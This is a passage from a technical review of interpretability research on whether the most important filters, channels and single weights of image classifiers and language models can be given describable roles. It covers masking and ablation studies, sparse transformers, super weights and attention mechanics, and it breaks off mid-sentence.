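The worked example is a photograph of a great white shark that also shows a seal and a boat. The network assigned 78.36% to "killer whale" and 4.07% to the correct class. The map highlighted the seal and the boat, so the researchers covered those areas and ran the network again.

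| Change to the photograph | Great white shark | Killer whale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07% | 78.36% |
| Seal covered | 11.83% | 53.47% |
| Seal and boat covered | 43.93% | 24.24% |
| Wider area covered | 58.73% | 12.88% |

Covering both the seal and the boat corrected the network's "killer whale" error, but covering the seal alone did not, which suggests that the network had not simply mistaken the seal for a killer whale. Covering a person or a patch of water, both of which were dark on the map, made the network more confident in "killer whale". The researchers suggest that the network associates the combination of a sea creature and a man-made structure with killer whales, because ImageNet's killer whale photographs often contain structures that resemble the boat.

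They also pasted the seal and boat into 40 photographs of great white sharks that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, but only by 3.75% on average. The paper doesn't describe a control in which an unrelated patch covers the same area.

A larger masking test did include a control. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images and collected the images it misclassified in the other half. In each one, they covered the highlighted pixels outside a box around the labelled object. On average, confidence in the correct class rose and confidence in the wrong class fell, both significantly (p < 0.05). Covering the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect on either (p = 0.854 and p = 0.695). The map therefore highlights background that contributes to errors in general, although the paper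 doesn't report how large the average effects were.

The appendix to *Where do Models go Wrong?* also compares the map with Grad-CAM, which explains a predicted class by highlighting a region of the image. Grad-CAM tends to highlight a whole object, while the filter-based map picks out details, such as a dog's ears. Covering the ears in one photograph made the network predict the correct breed. Some errors turned out to be mistakes in the dataset, such as a photograph labeled "passenger car" that the network reasonably classified as a locomotive.

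The study shows where in an image the important filters are active and which images share them, but it doesn't visualise what each filter detects, so we can't tell whether the ten filters in the shark case respond to boats, seals or any dark shape on bright water. All three descriptions fit the masking results but lead to different predictions for a photograph of a shark near a rock.

The researchers also did not repeat the masking with the ten filters removed, so the boat could have affected the prediction through other filters. The scores of the ten filters did fall by 80% as the mask grew, but some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the loss gradients shrink when the correct class becomes more probable.

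### Do the important units detect something recognisable?

Other researchers have supplied descriptions of the important parts, though for units and channels rather than weights. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, rank units by their influence, which is the gradient of a chosen quantity with respect to a unit's activation, averaged over a chosen set of images:

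influence of unit j = average over x of ∂g/∂z_j

Here z_j is the unit's activation and g is the part of the network above it. The quantity can be the score for one class or the difference between two class scores. The small network from the earlier sections outputs 2h1 − h2, so h1 has an influence of 2 and h2 an influence of −1 on every input. Like other plain gradients, influence can be high for a unit that is nearly always off.

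Leino and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping only the most influential units in a layer of 4,096 and switching off the rest. They used VGG16, an older image classifier, and chose the units separately for each of five ImageNet classes. The whole network recognised 14% of chainsaws and 65% of pelicans. With fewer than a quarter of the units, it recognised 71% and 95%, without labelling anything else as a chainsaw or a pelican. Units chosen by how strongly they activate gave only 21% and 79%. The researchers tried many combinations of positive and negative units and report the best, so these figures are probably optimistic. Even so, the comparison with activation shows that the units that respond most strongly to a class are often not the ones that most affect whether the network recognises it.

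They then used input attribution to find the part of a photograph that drives the top units. For a sports car, it traced the two most influential units in a middle layer to a wheel and the side of the car. When the researchers ranked units by the difference between "sports car" and "convertible", it traced the top unit to the hard roof in most of their examples. The roof is a plausible explanation of how the network distinguishes the two classes, which is a narrower question than "what makes this a car?". But the researchers didn't test this explanation by painting out the roof, and a few photographs can't show what else the unit responds to.

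Describing units over a whole dataset partly solves that problem. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied Network Dissection, which labels units with visual concepts, to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They compared each unit with 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched "airplane", although no training label named airplanes. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance.

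The researchers then removed units one at a time and ranked them for each scene by how much the accuracy for that scene fell. For "ski resort", the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers removed all four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table gives the results for larger sets of units.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
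|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 0.27% |

The same pattern held across the 365 scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking predicts which units matter on new photographs. This is the clearest case in which the important parts of a classifier can be given sensible names.

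The labels deserve some caution. Bau and colleagues counted an overlap (IoU) of 4% as a match, and the airplane unit reached only 9.0%. They compared each concept only with a unit's top 1% of activations and said little about its weaker responses. They also didn't cover the snow in a photograph to test whether the snow's effect passed through the snow unit.

Other work seems to contradict the result from Bau and colleagues. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing units selective for one class damages overall accuracy no more than removing other units. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) concluded that interpretable units are not critical to a network's performance on new data. But they call a unit interpretable when it is highly selective for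 a class, whereas Bau and colleagues look for overlap with a visual concept. The measures of damage also differ. Removing 20 units lowered the scene classifier's accuracy by 28 percentage points on ski resorts but by less than one point overall, so units can be crucial for one class while barely affecting average accuracy.

Bau and colleagues also found that units among the four most important for many scenes matched concepts better than units important to only one scene or none. For the 2024 proposal, this means that ranking weights for a single class could lead to the units that are hardest to label. Perhaps a unit important to only one scene detects a combination that the list of concepts has no name for. If so, a free-text description might capture it.

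### Putting the pictures and the scores in one display

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built interactive displays for GoogLeNet that combine attribution with synthetic images of what each channel detects. Each channel is shown as its synthetic image, and its score for a class is its activation times the gradient. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the display can show that channels for floppy ears supported the classification, and a heatmap shows where in the photograph they were active. Clicking on a channel shows which channels in earlier layers contributed to it and which channels in later layers it supports.

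That last feature comes close to inspecting weights, because a channel's contribution to a channel in the next layer is its activation multiplied by the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues consider attribution well founded there because the step from one layer to the next is almost linear. But they mention parameters only as a possible addition, for displays that would let people change a network.

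"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" calls its displays speculative and raises two doubts. Channels may not have a consistent meaning, since some respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars, and attribution may not be reliable, since researchers had found faults in many of the existing methods. The displays may also work less well on other networks, because GoogLeNet was chosen for its seemingly unusually meaningful units. The article shows that the parts fit together in one tool, but it doesn't test the explanations, either with removal tests or by measuring whether users make better predictions.

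In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) used names instead of pictures to label the channels of a network that rates the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. To find the names, they ran Network Dissection on X-rays with the affected areas marked. For each new X-ray, they applied integrated gradients to the last convolutional layer to find the channel that contributed most to the rating, then looked up its name.

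In all the X-rays of severe cases that the researchers show, the top channel was labeled "consolidation", which means that fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. The researchers also mapped where in the lung the channel contributed. The network learned this task from severity scores alone, although an earlier stage of its training used the names of lung diseases.

This is the most direct way to link an important part of the network to a word that a doctor would use, but the evidence is limited. The study covers a few X-rays and includes no removal test. It adds up absolute contributions, so a channel that lowers the rating could rank as high as one that raises it. Giving rare cases extra weight when training this kind of network had also increased the number of channels labeled "consolidation". If that label is common in the layer, it will often appear at the top by chance.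 Comparing the top channel's label with the labels of random channels would show how much the ranking adds.

Khakzar and colleagues also found that, in a network that classifies lung diseases, weighting rare diseases more heavily in training raised the number of channels with a recognisable concept from 65 to 100 but did not improve accuracy. Two networks that perform equally well can therefore differ in how many of their channels have a recognisable concept, and whether an important weight can be described may depend on how its network was trained.

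### SemanticLens and the audit of whole networks

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated much of this work. Their method needs no marked pixels, because it relies on CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space. It works as follows:

1. For each channel, collect the images that activate it most. About 30 were enough in the ImageNet experiments.
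2. Crop each image to the region that drives the channel, using concept relevance propagation (CRP).
3. Convert the crops into CLIP vectors and average them, so that one vector represents the channel.
4. Use CRP again to measure how relevant the channel is to each prediction.

A user can then search the network by typing a phrase. The method measures the similarity between the phrase's vector and each channel's vector, then subtracts the channel's similarity to an empty text. Suppose a channel has a similarity of 0.30 to "curved horns", 0.22 to "palm tree" and 0.24 to the empty text. It scores 0.06 for horns and −0.02 for palm trees, so it gets the label "curved horns". A channel that scores below zero on every phrase gets no label, and a person has to inspect it.

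To audit a class, someone lists the features the network should use and those it should not. For "ox" in a ResNet-50, the relevant channels included ones for horns and short, rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear in the training photographs of oxen. Dreyer and colleagues tested this reading with generated pictures that contained no ox. When the pictures showed only palm trees, only carts or only Indian people, the network gave a real ox the higher "ox" score in more than 98% of comparisons. When they showed all three, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the pictures.

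In this experiment, the researchers named what the important channels detect, used that to make a prediction about new images, and checked it, which was not possible in the shark study. The result also shows that the problem is limited, because the network still gave most real oxen a higher score than the misleading pictures.

Each of 26 further classes relied on at least one feature outside the list of valid ones, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". This is less alarming than it seems, for two reasons. Background can be legitimate evidence, so whether such a feature is a fault depends on who writes the list. The audit also rates a channel by its highest relevance on any test image, so a feature that matters in a single photograph can count against a class.

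The researchers audited a VGG-16 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin. Channels for red skin and for blue plasters were highly relevant to the prediction "not melanoma", and channels for rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". None of these should affect a diagnosis. To correct this, the researchers set 40 of the 512 channels in the second-to-last layer to zero. In a separate attempt, they retrained the network after removing affected photographs and pasting artefacts into others at random.

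Both remedies slightly improved accuracy on photographs without artefacts, particularly for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But the network without the 40 channels was still highly sensitive to the artefacts, and adding a red tint lowered its accuracy on harmless skin by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect. The labels had identified channels that detect red skin, but other channels must have carried the same information. An auditor who stopped after naming and removing the most relevant channels would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

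### Which steps the studies carried out

The six main studies cover different parts of the combined procedure.

| Study | Parts ranked | Removed the top parts | Described what they detect | Traced them to the image | Masked or inserted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues | Filters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leino and colleagues | Units and channels | Yes | Only on single photographs | Yes | No |
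| Olah and colleagues | Channels | No | Yes, with synthetic images | Position only | No |
| Bau and colleagues | Channels | Yes | Yes, with concept labels | No | No |
| Khakzar and colleagues | Channels | No | Yes, with concept labels | Position only | No |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Channels | Yes, for melanoma | Yes, with CLIP | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies ranks single weights. Levin and colleagues start from the gradients of weights but average them over each filter, and the others start from activations. The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the proposal, in which importance scores select a filter or channel and the description applies to all its weights. None of the studies masked part of an image both with the important filter intact and with it removed, which is the most direct way to show that the effect of masking depends on that filter. They also didn't ask people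 to describe important and random parts of the network without knowing which were which. The comparison of importance with concept overlap in the scene classifier comes closest to that control.

### Vision transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks and may not carry over to vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. Dreyer and colleagues compared popular networks using automatic measures of how readable their units are. One measure, clarity, is the average similarity between the CLIP vectors of a unit's example images. In a study with more than 200 people, the measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. Units in vision transformers were usually less clear than those in ResNets and more likely to respond to several unrelated things.

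Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to ReLU. In a ResNet, ReLU lets a high activation stand for the presence of a particular pattern, whereas many vision transformers use other activation functions, which make it easier for one unit to mix several signals. The cropping may also have contributed. CRP was not available for vision transformers, so they cropped the images using enlarged maps of the unit's activations. Less precise crops include more background, which lowers the clarity score whatever the unit detects.

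Important features in a vision transformer can still be readable when its single units are not. The features that people located well in the clicking task by Colin and colleagues also came from vision transformers, but they were directions in activation space, not single units. This adds a step for someone who starts from an important weight, because a direction draws on many units. The readable feature is therefore not at one end of a single weight, and its description applies to a whole group of weights.

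## Do important weights in language models have roles that can be described?

Research on image classifiers went no finer than filters and channels, but Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim have tested single weights in language models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced the pair's project, Weightpedia, in April. The project aims to find out whether a short program can correctly predict when a given weight matters. By July, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had automated the work and applied it to samples of weights from four models. Their study comes closest to the 2024 proposal, because they measure how important each weight is, describe when it matters and check the description on new text.

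Two of the four models are weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. Single weights were much easier to describe in these models than in ordinary, dense ones.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. They wanted to discourage superposition, in which features share units and weights, because a unit with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units.

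Training follows the usual procedure, except that after each step adjusts the weights, the algorithm keeps the largest ones in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all of them at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because it still receives gradients and may grow large enough to be kept.

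To test whether this makes a model simpler, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. They used learned masks to choose which units to keep, and froze every other unit at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

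One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark, and it needs only nine connections. An early neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to where the text must close. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of those connections serve other purposes.

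The researchers used another circuit to predict an error. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It measures the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat a long nested list as a flat one. The complete model, including the parts outside this circuit, made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

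These are good tests of an interpretation, but Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. The bracket circuit also has many more connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. A later section explains the dispute over whether small circuits like these faithfully represent the whole model.

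With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser also worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, so they don't expect such models to match the most capable systems.

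They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the two to translate their activations into each other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

### Writing a program for one weight

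Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measure importance by the change in the model's loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Their procedure for a single weight has five steps:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and record the rise in the loss and the change in the predictions at every token.
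2. Select the positions that account for 90% of the total change in the predictions, and show them to a language model.
3. Have the language model write 100 short Python programs. Each program examines a token and at most eight tokens on either side of it, then returns true where it expects the weight to matter.
4. For each program, run the original model twice more. In the first run, the weight is active only where the program returns true. In the second, it is active only everywhere else.
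5. Choose the program with the best score and test it on text that the language model has not seen.

The two runs in the fourth step give two numbers:

- recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with the weight active only where the program returns true) / (loss without the weight − original loss)
- inverse = the same fraction, but with the weight active only where the program returns false

A program passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it returns true for at most half of all tokens. The table gives an invented example.

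| Where the weight is active | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.3400 |
| Nowhere | 2.3410 |
| Only where the program returns true | 2.3401 |
| Only where the program returns false | 2.3408 |

Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the program returns true undoes 0.0009 of this rise, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.0002, so the inverse is 0.2. The program passes with an overall score of 0.8, which is the smaller of the recovery (0.9) and 1 minus the inverse (0.8).

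The limit on how often a program may return true excludes empty descriptions. A program that always returns true would recover the whole effect, because it would put the weight back for every token. A program that picks 40% of the tokens at random would recover about 40% of the effect and score about 0.4. With the limit at one half, random guesses score at most about 0.5, well below the threshold.

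Recovery can also exceed 1. One weight in a sparse model had a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22 for a program that looks for the word "as". With the weight active only at that word, the model predicted the text better than the original model did. Elsewhere, the weight made predictions slightly worse. A single importance score would have combined this benefit and harm.

This test is much stricter than matching a description to top examples, because it also checks the places where the weight shouldn't matter and measures the weight's effect on the output.

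### How many weights pass

The study sampled nonzero weights from four small models: the sparse Python model by Gao and colleagues, a sparse model and its dense counterpart, both trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model trained on a broad collection of text. The table gives the share of sampled weights that passed under each of two criteria.

| Model | One test on new text | Robust test |
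|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the first column, a weight counts if its program passes on one sample of new text. The abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, rounds these figures to 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. For the second column, the researchers repeated the scoring on ten separate samples. They counted a weight only if its score cleared the threshold and they could be confident that it was higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

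The abstract of the July version gives another range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%. Both ends lie between the two columns (12% is between 9.6% and 17.2%, and 31% is between 15.0% and 35.3%), which suggests a criterion stricter than one test but looser than the robust one. The robust rates are the safest to quote, because the repeated scoring showed how much luck can affect a single test. In the sparse models, about 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample. In Pythia-70m, only 47% did, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights came from the choice of text.

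The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share the same design and training text. Sparsity made weights about twice as likely to pass a single test and about six times as likely to pass the robust one. The Python model's higher rate is harder to attribute to sparsity alone, since code is more regular than prose and may suit short programs better.

The researchers point out that one can account for the great majority of parameters in the sparse models, because they are zero and therefore trivial to interpret. This adds little, since a weight of zero means there is no connection to explain. Of the connections that exist in the Python model, 85% failed the robust test.

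Removing a single weight changed the loss by anywhere from about 0.001 to less than 0.000001. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the weights had large effects, and most of those could be described. The dense models had few such weights, and their descriptions held up less well on new text.

This is the most encouraging result so far for the 2024 proposal. In a sparse model, ranking weights by importance and describing the top ones should work much better than describing weights at random. But some of this advantage may come from the measurement. When removing a weight barely changes the loss, rounding errors can be larger than the effect, and the language model has little to base a description on. The researchers mention this possibility, and also that weights with small effects might have roles their programs can't express. The same problem affects the dense models as a whole,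 since their computation is spread across many more weights.

### A digit detector and a speech-verb detector

One neuron in the sparse Python model responds mainly to numbers, and its activations alone would suggest the label "detects digits". It has nine nonzero input weights, and the procedure produced a separate description for each. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit numbers and some for three-digit numbers, while others respond to numbers more generally or have a different role. Together, the weights produce the behaviour that the label describes.

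Describing the weights therefore adds detail that the unit's description lacks. It also allows more specific predictions. For example, removing a weight for two-digit numbers should make the model worse at text containing 42 but not at text containing 7. A few of the nine descriptions are uncertain, though, because removing the weights they describe changed the loss by less than 0.00001.

A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers studied the 20 that could change a prediction most. They sorted these by their descriptions:

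| Role | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Raise the activation at verbs of speech | 6 |
| Lower it at verbs of thought, such as "believed" | 3 |
| Lower it at "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Respond to commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Respond to specific words or phrases | 3 |

The weights that lower the activation keep the neuron from activating on near misses, such as the word "believed", just as the negative weights do in the invented car unit. The neuron's top examples alone would not reveal this.

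Some entries in the table have weaker support than others. The weight for "would" and "could" had a recovery of 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, so its description failed badly. The researchers kept it in the group because it fits the roles of neighbouring weights, but their test was meant to catch descriptions that merely sound plausible.

### What a program can express

A program can predict when a weight matters without showing what the weight does. A weight might matter at two-digit numbers because it helps the model predict a third digit or because it keeps the model from predicting one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their results identify when a weight is active, not what it computes. Finding that out would still require following the signal from the neuron to the output, as in the circuit for quotation marks.

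The form of the programs limits what they can describe. Most check a single token, such as whether it is a digit or one of a few word fragments, and even the longer ones rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens. They can't easily express that a word refers to a person or is the subject of a sentence. Weights with such roles count as failures even if a person could describe them in a few words, so the pass rates may be too low.

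One weight in the circuit for quotation marks stops the model from closing a quotation too early. Programs could describe this weight only when they could examine earlier tokens as well as the current one. When they could examine only the current token, the best program scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a passage. When they could also examine the eight preceding tokens, the best score rose to 0.83.

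The researchers repeated the evaluation with four different language models writing the descriptions. The share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger describers found more descriptions. The four transformers ranked in the same order each time, so we can trust the comparison between sparse and dense models more than any particular percentage. A low percentage may partly reflect the describer's limited ability, and a better language model might raise it.

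### Describing groups of weights

A weight that has no clear role alone may have one as part of a group. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, looked for such groups in dense models well before the single-weight study. Their method starts from the idea that inputs with something in common should depend on the same parameters. In its simpler version, it gives each parameter a score for each input:

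sensitivity of parameter w on input x = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w)²

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y, and the average weights each answer by that probability. A high score means a slight change in the parameter would noticeably alter the model's predictions for this input. The method then splits the scores of all the inputs into shared patterns, called components, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which *Visualizing Weights* applied to filters.

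Suppose a model has three parameters and two components, A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 3). The parameters' scores are (4, 2, 0) for a photograph of a school bus, which is twice A, and (0, 1, 3) for a photograph of a zebra, which is B. The second parameter belongs to both components, so a high rank alone would not show which one made it important. Writing the scores in terms of the components shows that it was A for the bus and B for the zebra.

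To find out what a component represents, the researchers looked at the inputs that use it most. In a ResNet-50, the top examples of one component were school buses, followed by other yellow vehicles. The top examples of another began with zebras but also included striped fish and lizards. In a version of the early language model BERT that judges whether two questions ask the same thing, one component covered pairs that differ only in the place they mention, such as questions about the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune.

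Matena and Raffel also tested whether a component's parameters are connected to its top examples. They changed the parameters in the direction given by one component and measured how much the predictions changed for each input. They report that the effects confirmed the connection. But the labels come from the top examples alone, and nobody checked whether they can be used to predict which other inputs use the component. A group can also contain a very large number of parameters, so readers learn little about any one of them from the group's description. The next section covers parameter decomposition, which divides the weights themselves instead.

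### One weight that a dense model cannot do without

The single-weight study found few weights with large effects in its dense models, but some larger dense models have a weight with an enormous effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues call these super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). The table shows what happened when they removed one from Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

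| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so a ranking by size would not have put it first. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running the model once on any text and looking for a weight matrix where one input neuron has an unusually high activation and one output is unusually large. The weight connecting the two is probably responsible for the large output. Most of the models they examined had between one and three super weights, always in the matrix that carries the output of a feed-forward layer to the rest of the network.

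Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removals in five models and found the same collapse in perplexity. In five other models, they removed the largest weights from the same kind of matrix and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. However, they chose these weights only by size, and Yu and colleagues find super weights differently. The result shows that size is a poor guide to importance, but these five models may still contain super weights that nobody has looked for using Yu and colleagues' method.

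Yu and colleagues found that Llama-7B gives far more probability to very common tokens when its super weight is removed. The probability of "the" doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the top prediction without the super weight was "the", at 9.0%. Describing the weight as suppressing common words would only describe how the model fails without it.

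Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, provide a better description, although they set out to explain something else. In many language models, attention heads give a large share of their attention weight to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Li and colleagues traced its origin in Llama-2-7B:

1. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token has nothing before it, so the attention layer passes on its own signal. Later tokens receive an average over several signals.
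2. Averaging evens out differences. For example, the average of four independent signals varies only half as much as one signal does. The first token's signal therefore stands out.
3. In an early feed-forward layer, neuron 7890 responds strongly to this unusual signal and hardly at all to the other tokens.
4. Most of the neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero. A few large ones send its activation to particular places in the token's representation, including position 2533.
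5. The resulting extreme value persists through the following layers and leads their attention heads to focus on the first token.

Yu and colleagues list only one super weight for Llama-2-7B, the weight from neuron 7890 to position 2533 in that layer. The two groups therefore described the same connection in different ways.

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by preventing a token in the middle of a text from receiving information from earlier tokens. That token became a new attention sink. Exaggerating the variation in a token's signal also created a sink, but making the signal larger did not. The neuron thus appears to detect a token whose signal has not been averaged with those of other tokens, which is normally the first token in the text.

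The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the same chain from unusual weights to unusual activations and then to attention sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) add that the extreme activations create nearly constant signals, which work like extra parameters. They prevented these activations by changing how a model rescales its signals, without making it worse at predicting text. So language models don't seem to need a super weight, although a trained model that has one may collapse without it.

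This explanation is still incomplete. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and restored only the extreme activation that it normally causes, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. But the loss (the natural logarithm of the perplexity) rose from 1.74 to 7.10 without the weight and fell only to 6.58 with the activation restored. The recovered fraction is about 0.10, far below the 0.75 that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require, so the super weight must also do something important at other tokens.

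The description also has little to do with what a particular text is about. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 samples of text, and the same nine weights caused the largest spikes in activation every time. Attention sinks form even in text made of random tokens. If someone ranked the weights of such a model to learn why it gave a particular answer, a super weight could come first for almost any question. Standardising each weight's score against its usual score on other texts should help, as it did with the early filters of image classifiers.

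An important weight also isn't necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from about 61% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Training more of the top-ranked weights, up to 8,192, gave no better results. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%, though the researchers ran this comparison only once.

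## Can readings of weights explain what a transformer attends to?

The super weight in Llama-2-7B helps to explain why attention heads focus on the first token, which they do for almost any text. Other attention patterns depend on the text's content. Explaining one of these requires following a signal through an attention layer and finding which parameters shape it at each step.

### How an attention layer works

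A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. For each token, an attention layer goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query, entry by entry, with the key of the token itself and of each earlier token, and adds up the products. This gives one score for each of those tokens.
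3. It applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and adds up the results.
5. It multiplies this sum by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the token's vector.

Most transformers also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax. A layer usually has several heads, which run these steps in parallel, each using its own part of the four matrices.

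Suppose a text has two tokens and the layer has one head. The second token's query is 1.1, and the two keys are 1 and 0, so the scores are 1.1 and 0. Since e^1.1 is about 3 and e^0 is 1, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The values in the table already include the multiplication by W_O.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
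| Second | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |

The output is 0.65. The first token has three times the attention weight of the second but contributes less than a quarter of the output, because its value is small.

More attention to the first token would lower the output, since it would leave less for the second. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output would be 0.38. Setting the query to zero makes both scores zero and both attention weights 0.5, which raises the output to 1.1. The query weights that direct attention to the first token therefore lower this output, although the first token's own contribution is positive, and a map of the attention weights doesn't show this effect.

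### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace raised the problem in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) for recurrent networks (an older design for processing text) with an added attention layer. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores for the same words. They could also often replace the attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. In the example above, this would happen if both tokens had a value of 0.65, because any pair of attention weights would then give an output of 0.65.

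Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that such replacements prove less than they seem to. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so attention weights substituted afterwards, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained network would produce. They also trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. The original attention weights helped a simpler model more than the ones these networks learned. They also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

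The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention weights contain information about how a network processes a text, but they do not reliably rank what its prediction depends on. Sharkey and colleagues still gave much the same warning in 2025. An attention weight is the share of a token's value that is passed on. Explaining a prediction also requires knowing what that value contains and why the token's score was high, and both depend on the parameters.

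### What the parameters determine

Writing out the score shows where the parameters come in. If x is the vector of the token doing the attending and z is the vector of the token it may attend to, then:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K z)

The two matrices are the same for every text, and together they determine which features of x make the head attend to which features of z. W_V and W_O determine what a feature of z adds to the output once the head attends to it. A head can therefore attend to a token because of one feature and pass on another. For example, it could attend to a token because the token is a noun, and pass on whether the noun is plural.

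If features describe both vectors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

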